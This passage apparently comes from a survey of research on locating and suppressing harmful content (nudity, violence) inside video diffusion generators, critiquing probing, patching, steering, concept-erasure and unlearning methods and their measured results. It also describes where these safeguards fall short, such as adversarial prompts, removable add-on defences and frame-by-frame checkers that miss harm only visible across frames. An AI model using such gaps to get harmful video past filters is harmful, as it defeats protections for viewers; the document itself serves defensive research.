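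*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested a direction in activation space instead of a head. The researchers trained a probe to tell whether a ball rolls left or right, then added the probe's "right" direction to the activations during the noisiest part of generation. They used only random starts from which the ball normally rolled left, so any ball that rolled right did so because of the intervention. As a control, they added the "left" direction, which should change nothing. The direction had a causal effect in all three video diffusion models they tested. This is good evidence about movement in a generator because the result is visible in the video. The researchers chose left or right because it was the simplest property for which they had a usable direction, and there may be no such direction for a punch.

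More complex movements could need many directions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), researchers tried to change the angle of motion that a model represents. Using one to five directions left an average error of more than 50 degrees, and it took about 20 directions to reduce the error to 12 degrees. They measured this with a separate probe, so the experiment does not show what a generated video would look like.

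*Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) studied generators that produce frames in sequence. After fine-tuning, such a model could skip 15 of its 30 layers (8 to 22) after the first few denoising steps and still keep the objects, layout and motion of the original video. Intervening on those layers late in generation would then change little. However, the fine-tuning may have moved some of their work elsewhere, so the original model could depend on them in later steps too.

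### Where physics is readable and where damage matters

The gap between reading and intervening is clearest in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), which does both in the same models. The paper examines where video generators represent whether an event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, is physically possible.

Real clips with known labels have no denoising history from which to record internal states. One study therefore ran the generator backwards, from each clip to noise, and recorded the activations on the way. With 20 backward steps, the recovered noise still reproduced the clip fairly well, but probe accuracy in Wan was only 57%, compared with 82% with 100 steps. Someone who traces a real harmful video with too few steps could miss the signal even though the reconstruction looks right.

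Probes on the compressed video alone did no better than chance, so the signal arises inside the transformer. It was easiest to read at block 22 of 30 in Wan, block 21 in CogVideoX and block 17 in LTX.

The researchers then generated new videos while disturbing one block at a time, at every denoising step:

disturbed output = output + α × spread of the token's values × random noise

Disturbing blocks 0 to 8 in Wan made its videos look least plausible, with the strongest effect around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its early blocks, and LTX in both its early and late blocks. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the models establish physical structure early, but that it becomes easy to read only later.

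That is plausible, but noise in an early block disturbs every block after it and may damage the whole video. The researchers also scored the results with their own probes, which might classify a damaged video as impossible. Copying a block's state from a possible event into an impossible one would test the explanation more directly, because the model normally produces both states.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports a much cleaner result, but most of it follows from the design. The model, VideoMAE, turns a video into internal representations and does not generate one. Alam trained a probe at layer 5 to recognise impossible events, which it did with 70.1% accuracy, and added the probe's own weight vector to the activations. At that layer, this must change the probe's score:

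new score = old score + α × length of the probe's weight vector

With a large enough α, the probe classifies every video as impossible, whether or not the model uses this direction. Adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 had no effect because the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before those layers. Alam instead interprets this result as evidence that physics is localised in layer 5 and earlier.

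### Reading safety from the latent

According to *Pulling The REINS*, a linear boundary can separate a video model's intermediate-layer activations for safe videos from those for unsafe ones, even early in denoising.

Khatri and Prabhu (2026), in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, tested probes that detect explicit content in CogVideoX's latent after the last denoising step, just before the decoder turns it into pixels. They collected 11,039 ten-second clips, taking the explicit ones from adult websites and the rest from YouTube. The better probe flagged 95.99% of the explicit clips (recall), and 98.63% of the clips it flagged were explicit (precision), which gives a combined F1 score of 97.29%. The probe takes about 5 milliseconds per clip, so a service could use it to stop a video before decoding.

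The score may not carry over to generated videos. Khatri and Prabhu trained the probe on latents of real footage and acknowledge that the generator's own latents may differ. The two classes also come from different kinds of website, so the probe could partly rely on lighting, camera position or compression.

Even a perfect probe score would be little evidence of where the model forms sexual content. After the last step, the latent is the finished video in compressed form, so it must contain everything visible in the video. At an earlier layer, a probe may only be detecting the meaning of the prompt. Probing is therefore weaker evidence than patching, which tests whether changing the state changes the video.

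### Choosing a layer in the text encoder

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents CLEAR, a method for choosing where to erase a concept based on its readability. CLEAR searches the 24 blocks of the T5 text encoder for the one where the concept separates best from everything else.

The researchers start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a stunt performer with and without a parachute. A sparse autoencoder splits the encoder's activations into features, and each feature gets two weights:

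shared weight = activation on prompts without the concept ÷ largest such activation of any feature

specific weight = 1 − shared weight

Adding up the feature activations with each set of weights gives a shared total and a specific total. The search then favours layers with a low value of this objective:

separability loss = log(1 + shared total ÷ (specific total + a tiny constant))

In a hypothetical example, a layer with a shared total of 6 and a specific total of 2 has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. With the totals reversed, the loss is about 0.29. Training alternates between improving the autoencoder and adjusting a set of preferences over layers, until nearly all the preference falls on one layer. When someone uses the generator, CLEAR takes the specific part of that layer's activation, multiplies it by a factor (ten in the main experiments), and subtracts the result from the activation.

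Erasing the concept "French horn" from Wan2.2-5B reduced the share of frames in which a classifier found the instrument from 70.4% to 7.8%. The best earlier method left it in 26.4% of frames according to the paper's results table, or 26.8% according to its introduction. Across ten kinds of object, the average fell from 61.8% to 12.8%. The videos also matched their prompts less well, with a consistency score of 0.190 instead of 0.249.

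The formula for the specific weight may explain some of that loss. A feature that is inactive on the prompts without the concept gets a specific weight of one, even if it is unrelated to the concept. For example, if those prompts never mention snow, CLEAR may treat a snow feature as part of the French horn concept and subtract it too.

The layer CLEAR selects is also not the one where erasure is strongest. For nudity, it selected block 18. The table shows the results of intervening at other blocks and the error rate of a nudity probe at each one.

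| Block | Probe error | Frames with nudity | Match with the prompt (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 67.3% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.2 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 14 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.4 |
| 18 | 0.5% | 32.9% | 19.3 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 13.4% | 16.5 |
| 22 | 0.5% | 28.0% | 18.5 |

Intervening on block 18 left the most nudity but preserved the rest of the prompt best. In the main results, intervening on the same block left only 11.1%, perhaps because the intervention's strength differed. Good separation seems to reduce damage to other content here, which is valuable in a defence, but it does not identify the layer on which nudity depends most.

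CLEAR cannot show where a video generator forms motion or events, because the text encoder runs before the first frame exists. The encoder processes the word "punch", and some later part of the model has to turn that word into an arm moving across several frames. CLEAR also reduced nudity in the image generator FLUX.1[dev] from 74.0% to 18.0%, which suggests that what it finds is not specific to video. Xie and colleagues tested objects, people, nudity and artistic styles, and left relations and more complex concepts to future work. The hardest prompts for CLEAR may be those in which no word is harmful but the described action becomes dangerous as the video goes on. *TrajShield* (2026) defends against such prompts by rewriting them.

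### A circuit for the outcome of an action

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) patches activations between two videos with different outcomes, but in a classifier rather than a generator. The model, a 12-layer video transformer called ViViT, labels the action in a clip. In one clip, a bowling ball hits the pins, and in the other it rolls into the gutter. The model labels both "bowling", so any difference in how it represents success and failure is internal.

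That difference grew more than threefold between layer 5 and the last layer. Chereddy copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the difference this recovered at the last layer. Attention blocks recovered 38% to 54% and MLP blocks 42% to 60%. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers the evidence and the MLPs combine it into the concept of success.

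The percentages are less informative than they look because of how Chereddy defines recovery:

recovery = length of the change caused by the patch ÷ length of the original difference

The direction of the change affects only the sign of the result, which is negative if the change points away from the successful run. Suppose the original difference is (10, 0) and a patch changes the state by (1, 5). The formula gives a recovery of 51%, although the patch has closed only 10% of the gap. Some of the reported recovery could therefore be disturbance, and a patch from an unrelated video would have helped to rule this out. The ranges for attention and MLPs also overlap, and in layer 10 attention had the larger effect.

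The 14 reported figures add up to about 672%, so the blocks' contributions cannot be separate shares of a single total. The blocks probably duplicate some of the same processing or pass on information from one another. Chereddy argues that removing one "harmful" component from such a model would probably fail, which is reasonable if several blocks can supply the same information.

A probe in the same study distinguished the two clips with 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards. Chereddy does not take this as evidence that the probe detected success or failure, because it could have used any superficial difference between the two videos. Chereddy acknowledges that the same objection applies to the patching, since the clips may differ in background as well as outcome.

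The ViViT classifier receives finished frames in which the ball has already hit or missed the pins, and it processes them once. A generator has to settle the outcome while the frames are still mostly noise, then keep it consistent over dozens of denoising steps. The blocks that recognise a strike in ViViT therefore do not indicate which blocks in Wan or CogVideoX would produce one.

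## Ways of neutralising unsafe content in video generators

Researchers can build a defence without knowing which part of a video generator produces violence or nudity. They look for an internal state that distinguishes safe videos from unsafe ones, change it, and count how many unsafe videos the generator still produces. A low count shows that the change works as a defence, but is only indirect evidence of what caused the unsafe content.

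### Changing the prompt's vectors

The simplest defences act on the prompt after the text encoder has converted it into vectors. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) encodes a list of forbidden terms and treats the space spanned by their vectors as a "toxic subspace". To find risky tokens in a prompt, it leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the rest, and measures the distance from this average to the subspace. It treats a token as risky if leaving it out gives a distance more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens. It then removes the part of that token's vector that lies in the toxic subspace and projects the rest onto the space spanned by the prompt's own vectors.

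They tested this on 296 unsafe video requests from the SafeSora collection, with GPT-4o as the judge. In CogVideoX-5B, the share of videos judged unsafe fell from 75.8% to 30.3% for sexual prompts, but only from 80.1% to 59.0% for violent ones. The smaller drop may be because violent content depends less on a few recognisable words.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, combine a similar projection with a change to classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the model makes an extra prediction for the forbidden concept, and the method pushes the result away from it:

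guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × [(prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt) − μ × (prediction for the concept − prediction without prompt)]

The guidance accounts for most of the reduction in unsafe content. In AnimateDiff, an older generator based on a U-Net, detectors found the forbidden concept at a rate of 73.9% with no defence, 48.4% with the changed prompt alone, 11.9% with the guidance alone and 3.9% with both. Generation took 1.4 times as long. On SafeSora, the average unsafe rate fell from 72.9% to 37.9% with VideoEraser and to 48.9% with SAFREE. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that VideoEraser works better for concrete concepts, such as a particular celebrity, than for broad ones such as nudity.

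### Steering at half depth

REINS, the steering method of Kundu and colleagues, changes activations inside the transformer instead. It needs one direction per model, which the researchers compute as follows:

1. Generate 500 videos from prompts likely to produce harm, and store the activations after each block.
2. Label every video safe or unsafe with a classifier.
3. For each block, average the activations over all tokens and over the first half of the denoising steps, so that a single vector represents each video.
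4. Find the direction along which these vectors depend most strongly on the labels, and orient it towards the safe videos.

For the last step, they use supervised principal component analysis, which looks for the unit vector *u* that maximises

uᵀ Rᵀ H Y Yᵀ H R u

*R* has one row per video, *Y* contains the labels, and *H* subtracts averages. This looks more complicated than it is. With only two labels, the solution is just the difference between two averages:

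direction = (average of safe videos − average of unsafe videos) ÷ length of that difference

The paper does not state this, but it follows from the formula. An appendix describes combining six components, which would require labels for several kinds of harm. The safe and unsafe videos come from different prompts rather than minimal pairs, so the direction includes anything else that tends to differ between them. For example, if unsafe videos more often show people close up, the direction will also point away from close-ups.

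During the first half of generation, REINS multiplies the direction by a strength λ and adds it to every token at one block. It then rescales each channel, meaning each entry of the token vectors, to its original length across all tokens. For example, a channel with the values 3 and −4 at two tokens has a length of 5. Adding 2 changes the values to 5 and −2 and the length to 5.39. Rescaling turns the values into 4.64 and −1.86, which restores the length to 5 and still leaves both values shifted in the intended direction. Kundu and colleagues added rescaling because plain addition could oversaturate the picture or shift its colours.

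They choose the block by trying several and taking the one with the highest safety rate among those that roughly preserve quality. In all nine models, the final choice was the middle block, such as block 15 of 30 in Wan 2.1. The strength λ varied much more, from 5 in Wan 2.1 to 410 in the image-to-video version of CogVideoX-5B. It roughly followed a power law, so one can estimate it for a new model from this quantity:

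λ ∝ (length of the activation ÷ cosine between activation and direction)^1.3

### How much REINS leaves unsafe

The safety rate is the share of videos that a classifier labels safe. The table shows it before and after steering on SafeSora and a second benchmark, SafeWatch-Bench. The last column shows how often a video-quality model rated the steered video's appearance above the original's, so 50% means no difference.

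| Generator | SafeSora, safety rate | SafeWatch-Bench, safety rate | Visual quality wins, SafeSora |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.56 → 0.92 | 0.29 → 0.54 | 62.0% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.39 | 54.0% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.24 → 0.44 | 51.5% |
| Mochi-1 | 0.41 → 0.62 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 49.0% |
| Allegro | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.32 → 0.43 | 25.5% |
| LTX-Video | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.46 → 0.74 | 62.5% |
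| CogVideoX-5B, from an image | 0.47 → 0.70 | 0.08 → 0.30 | 20.0% |
| LTX-Video, from an image | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 12.0% |
| Wan2.2-5B, from an image | 0.44 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 13.0% |
| Mean | 0.51 → 0.74 | 0.25 → 0.46 | 38.9% |

Steering with a single added vector made every model safer on both benchmarks. On average, REINS reduced the number of unsafe videos by a little under half on SafeSora, leaving 26% of videos unsafe, and by about 28% on SafeWatch-Bench, leaving 54% unsafe. A service that relied on REINS alone would still show its users a lot of harmful content.

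Kundu and colleagues say that steering preserves video quality. Steered videos had a mean win rate against unsteered ones of 49.2% for motion on SafeSora and 61.9% on SafeWatch-Bench. For visual quality, the rates were 38.9% and 47.4%. On SafeSora, the six text-to-video models averaged about 51% for visual quality, but the three models that start from an image averaged 15%, so the judge preferred the unsteered video in most of the image-to-video cases.

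The safety rate can also be misleading on its own. When the researchers steered late blocks at a fixed strength, the rate reached 1.0 because generation had collapsed and the classifier found no violence in the ruined videos. This result also complicates their explanation that steering fails in late blocks because too little computation remains. The late change clearly affected the output, so the problem may be that too few blocks remain to turn the altered activations into a coherent video.

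With the same steering direction, REINS raised Wan 2.1's safety rate from 0.42 to 0.79 on 500 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an attack on image generators. This was a larger gain than on ordinary prompts. The adversarial prompts were not designed to defeat REINS, so an attacker who knew about the steering might do better.

The prompt filter LlamaPromptGuard-2 helped slightly more under this attack than on ordinary prompts, although the paper says it collapsed. It raised the safety rate from 0.42 to 0.61 on the adversarial prompts and from 0.52 to 0.67 on the ordinary ones. The filter is an odd choice for comparison, since it belongs to a toolkit for securing AI agents.

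Kundu and colleagues do not report steering with a random direction of the same length. That control would show whether any change of this size to the activations makes videos safer, perhaps by making them blander. Their nearest comparison applies the same analysis to the noisy latent instead of the activations. Steering the latent changed nothing at low strength and turned the videos into noise or a single colour at high strength. In between, the safety rate was 0.49, slightly below the 0.52 without a defence. This shows the latent is a poor place to steer, but it is little evidence about other directions inside the transformer.

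Some evidence suggests that REINS does more than damage the output. In Wan 2.1, the judge rated the look of steered and original videos about equally, and a second classifier, trained on the other benchmark, showed the same pattern across blocks. The direction could still work by reducing the number of people or the amount of action. Its 80% win rate for motion in Wan 2.1 would fit this explanation, because calm scenes are easier to animate.

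### Features that follow a concept through the video

REINS adds the same vector to every token, including those that depict the sky. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to limit the change to the part of the video that shows the concept. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that SAeUron uses for images.

Their sparse autoencoder is convolutional. It computes each feature from a small neighbourhood of positions and applies the same weights everywhere in the frame, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder ignores how the tokens are arranged. It processes each time position separately, and a training penalty discourages the background features from flickering from one time position to the next.

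The autoencoder has two groups of features:

activation ≈ constant + contribution of context features + contribution of concept features

During training, the generator's attention to the concept's words gives a rough outline of where the concept appears. Inside the outline, the context features are suppressed, so the concept features must reconstruct what is missing. Outside it, the context features must reconstruct the scene, and a penalty suppresses the concept features. The autoencoder is therefore trained with information about the concept's location, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has to learn its features without it.

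Wang and colleagues then select the features that respond most specifically to the concept:

score = average activation on the concept × log(average activation on the concept ÷ strongest rival activation)

The rival is either the background or another concept, whichever activates the feature more. A negative logarithm counts as zero, and the method drops features that respond too inconsistently. For example, a feature that averages 2.0 on nudity and 0.5 on its strongest rival scores 2.77, while one that averages 0.2 and 0.01 scores 0.60. The second feature is more selective but scores lower because the score also increases with the strength of the response.

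At each denoising step within a chosen interval, the selected features produce a map of where the concept is active. The method multiplies this map by a second one, which is high where the context features are weak, and applies a threshold. The resulting mask can follow a moving body from frame to frame, and it also adapts as the body takes shape during denoising. The mask then determines where guidance applies:

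new prediction = prediction with the prompt − s × mask × (prediction with the prompt − prediction with a safe prompt)

The formula leaves the prediction unchanged where the mask is zero, and gives exactly the prediction for the safe prompt where the mask and the strength *s* are both one. In effect, the model follows a different prompt in the region marked by the features.

On 100 test prompts, EraseSAE reduced the nudity rate from 28.25% to 2.62% in CogVideoX-5B and from 68.13% to 7.13% in HunyuanVideo, as measured by running NudeNet on every frame. On Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, the rate with EraseSAE was between 2.6% and 6.8%. Fine-tuning with T2VUnlearning lowered the rate in CogVideoX almost as much, to 2.88%, so EraseSAE's main advantage there is that it does less damage to the videos. Its videos scored 75.0 for structural similarity to the undefended ones, where 100 means identical,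 compared with 42.4 for T2VUnlearning. The paper's claim that the added time is negligible holds for CogVideoX but not for HunyuanVideo, where the extra prediction nearly doubles generation time, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds per frame.

The method also worked for the faces of five public figures. A detector's average recognition rate for the erased person fell from 63.4% to 8.0% in CogVideoX and from 67.1% to 19.2% in HunyuanVideo.

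### What the features do

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using the selected features in HunyuanVideo.

| Intervention | Nudity rate | Similarity to the original video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.13% | – |
| Subtract the features | 51.30% | 62.3 |
| Set all activations in the masked region to zero | 6.56% | 53.5 |
| Use the mask to place guidance | 7.13% | 65.7 |

Subtracting these features left about three quarters of the nudity. The subtraction was strong enough to matter, since it changed the videos slightly more than the guidance did. The features evidently affect the picture, but most of the nudity does not depend on them.

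Several explanations are possible. The autoencoder may fail to capture part of the concept. HunyuanVideo also combines text and video in every block, so later blocks could restore the concept from the prompt. Alternatively, the features may mostly detect nudity that other components produce. Patching the features from a run that generates nudity into one that generates clothed people, and vice versa, would help distinguish these explanations.

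Zeroing everything in the masked region worked, which shows that the mask is in the right place. It reveals little about the features, because removing all the activations for a person's body would remove almost anything about that body. The features are therefore good evidence that the activations carry information about nudity and its position, but weak evidence about what causes the nudity. The defence only needs the features to detect and locate nudity, not to cause it.

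It is less clear whether the method needs a sparse autoencoder at all. An ordinary autoencoder left 12.76% nudity and the full version left 7.13%, so the convolutional design helps. But the main comparisons omit the obvious alternative of taking the mask directly from the attention maps used to train the autoencoder.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, learn where to intervene in a different way. They train small modules that move activations towards a safe replacement, and a gate controls the strength for each token:

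gate = visual signal × denoising-step signal × prompt signal

All three signals lie between 0 and 1. If each is 0.9, the gate is 0.73, but if one falls to 0.1, the gate is only 0.08. The word "beach" in a prompt should therefore not trigger the defence unless something in the video also looks like nudity. The method focuses on concepts with a clear safe replacement, such as clothes for nudity. A fight has no equally obvious substitute, and for violence Liao and colleagues claim success only for visible blood and narrowly defined gore.

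### A permanent change from five pairs of prompts

All the defences so far run alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, write the change into the weights instead. They start with five pairs of prompts, such as "naked woman bathed in warm sunlight" and the same sentence without "naked", and can add pictures to the prompts as well. At a chosen layer, they average the differences in activation:

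refusal vector *r* = average of (activation for the unsafe input − activation for the safe input)

The name comes from research on refusal in language models, but a video generator with this change does not refuse. It produces a video in which the concept should be missing. To get this effect, the method uses nearly the same projection as Dong and colleagues did in Kosmos-G: it subtracts the part of each activation that lies along *r*, multiplied by a strength λ. Dong and colleagues compute the projection every time the model runs. Facchiano and colleagues avoid this because the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix *W*, and one can apply the projection to *W* once instead:

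new W = W × (I − λ × r rᵀ ÷ |r|²)

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For example, if *W* is the single row (2, 5), *r* points along the first axis and λ is 1, the new row is (0, 5). For the activation (3, 4), the old weights give 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26 and the new ones give 20. Changing the activation to (0, 4) and keeping the old weights also gives 20, so editing the weights is equivalent to editing the activation. The weight edit takes about 0.4 hours on a graphics processor and adds nothing to generation time.

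Since *r* may also contain harmless content, the researchers restrict it to a smaller subspace. They use contrastive principal component analysis to find directions that vary a lot among the five differences but little among neutral prompts about subjects such as dogs and trees. This step is less well founded than the basic method. It first subtracts the average difference, which is the refusal vector, so if all five pairs differed identically, nothing would remain to analyse. After this subtraction, five pairs also give at most four independent directions, but the best results came with 100 directions. Most of these must come from the neutral prompts, unless the researchers counted tokens or denoising steps separately.

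The basic vector accounts for most of the reduction in unsafe videos. In Open-Sora, the share of pornographic prompts that led to an unsafe video fell from 44.7% to 18.0% with the basic vector and to 13.4% with the full refinement. On smaller subsets of the same category, the share with the refined method ranged from 17.5% to 25.4%, so the gain from refinement is smaller than the variation between subsets.

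Across five categories of the benchmark T2VSafetyBench, the refusal vector cut Open-Sora's average unsafe rate from 48.9% to 12.6%. In ZeroScope, an older model, it cut the rate on SafeSora from 68.1% to 9.9%, while SAFREE left 43.1%. The abstract gives the average reductions as 36.3% and 58.2%, but these are percentage points, and the relative reductions are about 74% and 85%. NullSCE, which fine-tunes the model, left 25.5% in Open-Sora, but that average omits gore. Without gore, the refusal vector's average is 14.4%, still clearly better.

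These reductions are larger than those REINS achieved, but the models, prompts and judges were different. Visual quality, measured by a video version of the FID, hardly changed on average. In the paper's examples, some edits seem to change the scene sensibly, such as by adding a railing where a toddler climbs onto a window ledge.

Some of the prompt pairs differ in more than the unsafe content. The nudity pairs differ in one word, but one gore pair contrasts a serial killer "in the darkness" with a doctor "in the light", so the gore vector may also remove darkness. One pair for dangerous actions replaces a tiger with a kitten, so that vector might also make animals smaller.

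A test with several concepts suggests that the vectors overlap. Facchiano and colleagues added them one after another and measured the results on 100 prompts. With vectors for pornography, copyright, public figures and dangerous actions in place, 32% of the copyright prompts still led to violations. Adding the vector for gore reduced this to 8%, although gore is unrelated to copyright. It also more than doubled the quality distance for dangerous actions, from 250 to 579 (lower is better), so some of the apparent protection may come from general damage to the model.

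### Fine-tuning the generator

Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, train small added layers so that the model's prediction for a concept moves away from that concept:

training target = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with the concept − prediction without prompt)

In one study, short prompts were not enough to train a video generator to forget a concept. A model trained to forget "beagle dog" could still generate one when the prompt added that it was running on a lawn. The training therefore used longer prompts, which a language model wrote around each concept. In HunyuanVideo, this reduced the share of frames with nudity from 78.1% to 12.7%. Without the longer prompts, the share fell only to 50.7%.

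Raising the strength η from 3 to 7 reduced nudity to 1.2%, but it also lowered the model's score for depicting ordinary objects from 87.0 to 73.5. Two training terms limit this loss. One confines the change to the region where the model attends to the concept, and the other trains the model to keep a related harmless concept, such as "person". Without the second term, the object score fell to 68.4.

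### The same defences in different laboratories

HunyuanVideo is useful for comparison because three groups tested the same defences on it. The table shows the share of unsafe output in each test. Negative prompting, a common practice, replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with a description of unwanted content.

| Defence | Ye and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Rudnik and colleagues |
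|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 68.1% | 53.1% |
| Negative prompt | 55.4% | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| SAFREE | 48.4% | 46.4% | 26.1% |
| T2VUnlearning | 12.7% | 10.9% | 23.0% |

*FOMO* (Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last column, which averages results over four sets of nudity prompts. T2VUnlearning removed 84% of the nudity in the first two tests but 57% in this one, where it was only slightly better than SAFREE. Even without a defence, CogVideoX-5B produced nudity in 61.8% of frames in Ye and colleagues' study and 28.25% in Wang and colleagues', so a rate of 3% in one paper may not be better than 10% in another.

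Rudnik and colleagues also applied ESD, the older fine-tuning method for images. It left only 1.8% of the output unsafe, by far the lowest figure in their test, but it removed much of the scene along with the nudity. Its videos scored 0.20 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.65 for FOMO, the team's own method, which left 19.5% of the output unsafe.

FOMO is one of the few methods designed to erase a movement, such as running, while keeping the person and the background. It ranks attention heads by how much their output differs between frames, then fine-tunes the model to change the output of the highest-ranked heads. In a separate test of unsafe content, FOMO reduced the share of violent results from 59.0% to 7.8%, while SAFREE reduced it to 47.6%.

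The ranking of heads is correlational, and the basketball experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues showed that a head can track a movement without controlling it. Changing the selected heads may still erase a movement well, but this does not show that those heads normally produce it. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would be a useful comparison.

### Which generators researchers have tested

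The generators whose size these papers state have between 1.3 and 5 billion weights. The three main methods were tested on mostly different generators. The main results of REINS and EraseSAE share only CogVideoX-5B, and the refusal vector's results come from Open-Sora and ZeroScope. Xie and colleagues tested CLEAR on Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B.

All of these generators have public weights, which researchers need to change activations. None of the studies discussed here tests a proprietary system. OpenAI described classifiers as the safeguards for Sora 2, and Runway did the same for its live video. In those descriptions, neither company says whether it also intervenes inside its models.

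## What a full causal trace of harmful video would require

Activation patching on an image needs little more than two prompts that differ in one word and a detector for the finished picture. Video needs a different kind of pair, patches that cover several frames, a measure that follows the action, and far more computing time.

### Harm that exists only across frames

A still picture of a child's hand near a stove is unremarkable. In a video, the order of the frames determines whether the child is reaching for the hot plate or pulling back from it.

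*TrajShield*, the prompt-rewriting defence, separates the risk in a state from the risk in a transition. A language model expands the prompt into three states, a beginning, a middle and an end, and gives each one three scores from 0 to 1. Content risk is the harm in the state itself, transition risk is the harm in the change from the previous state, and prospective risk is the harm the scene would lead to if it continued. In the paper's example, a heated argument turns into shoving. Each state may look acceptable alone, but the change between them is an escalation. The method takes each state's largest score and rewrites the story from the first state where that score exceeds a threshold.

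This works well as a defence. Across six generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the average share of sequential-action prompts that led to a harmful video fell from 60% to 14%. However, the method analyses only prompts and has no access to the generator's internal states. The paper's "causal origin" of a risk is a point in a story that a language model predicted, so identifying it cannot show which part of a generator produces a shove.

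*TrajShield* also treats harm that the prompt does not mention and harm that no single frame shows as one problem, although they often occur separately. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, 23.8% of 130 harmless requests set in risky situations led to harmful video, compared with 2.7% of ordinary control requests. But most of this unrequested harm was visible in single frames, and a frame-by-frame checker handled it fairly well.

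Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, study the harm that such a checker misses. Suppose a checker scores every frame and blocks a clip if the highest score exceeds a threshold:

clip score = highest frame score

Shuffling the frames leaves the highest score unchanged, so the checker must treat a harmful clip and its shuffled version alike. The same is true of any checker that averages the frames' vectors. In either case, no choice of threshold can separate the two clips.

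To find out whether people see a difference, the researchers showed 110 participants 61 suspect clips and 64 harmless ones in five forms. Each participant saw only one form.

| What people saw | Suspect clips they would block | Harmless clips they would block |
|---|---|---|
| Video in the right order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
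| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The reversed video is the most informative comparison. It moves as smoothly as the original, so the fall from 70.6% to 12.9% must come from the reversed order of events rather than jerky motion.

These clips had been selected because an AI judge rated them harmful and their sampled frames passed a checker, so they do not show how often such clips occur. To estimate that rate, Cao and colleagues gave the generator LTX-Video a benchmark's prompts without rewording them. The rate varied with the type of prompt. For 32.7% of 52 prompts about sequential actions, at least one of four random starts produced such a clip. For 71 prompts whose danger lay in a link between innocent elements, no start did.

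The violence in such a clip could depend on a relation between two time positions, such as a fist drawn back in one and extended in the next. A trace may then find no state that represents violence at any one moment. Patching either position alone might change nothing, just as restoring one component does nothing in a circuit that needs two.

### When the content comes from a picture

Many video generators accept a starting picture along with the prompt. If the picture shows a raised knife, the model can generate an attack even when the prompt doesn't mention violence. Adding noise to the prompt's vectors, as Basu and colleagues did with image generators, would not change the picture. A researcher who corrupted only the prompt might wrongly conclude that no internal state matters, because the picture could still produce the harmful video.

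*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found a similar result in nine models that answer questions about pictures. Patching only the text tokens changed between 0% and 2% of the answers, while patching the image tokens had nearly the full effect. These models produce text, so the result is only an analogy. In FLUX.2, by contrast, the text's padding tokens carried colour and style from a reference picture. A trace of an image-to-video generator would have to cover both image tokens and text tokens, including the padding.

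A full trace would also need a controlled change to the picture, such as editing the knife into a spoon and changing nothing else. Two pictures and two prompts ("he lunges forward" and "he steps back") give four runs to compare. Suppose the harm score is 0.9 for the knife with the lunge and 0.1 for the other three combinations. Kadu and colleagues' formula then gives an interaction of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. In this example, neither the picture nor the prompt is harmful without the other, so a trace that varied only one of them would give half of the explanation.

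How a model prepares the starting picture can also matter. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for videos that start from a picture and a prompt, tested three open models and two commercial ones. Three of the five crop the starting picture and two resize it. If the knife is near the edge, cropping could remove it and make the two pictures identical.

### Patches that break the video

A patched video can stop being harmful simply because the patch has made it incoherent. This risk is greater than with a single image, because the copied states have to fit the states at neighbouring times as well as the rest of the frame.

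Li and colleagues saw a basketball hang in the air in one clip. At the second denoising step, the model still favoured the physically sensible location for the ball at one time position. By the third step, a neighbouring time position that had settled early had pulled the ball to the wrong place. If a researcher patched a fist into a single time position, neighbouring positions could override it in the same way, or the video could show an arm in two places.

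The safest approach is to patch all the time positions of the event together, then move to smaller segments once that works. The segments are not interchangeable, however. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* that a few dimensions in video transformers take extremely large values, especially at the first time position and along the borders of the frame. A state from the first position would therefore be a poor replacement for one from the middle of the clip.

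*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) is the closest existing work to a causal study of violent action. Liu and Zhang set the vectors for a verb such as "kicks" to zero in all 30 cross-attention layers of Wan 2.1. This weakened pushing, biting and kicking but had almost no effect on punching. The intervention is close to deleting the word from the prompt, so it shows that the model uses the word but not where the model turns the word into movement.

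They also shrank the part of the position encoding that represents time. The videos became almost static, losing camera movement and background motion along with the violence. Measuring only violence would have made this intervention look successful.

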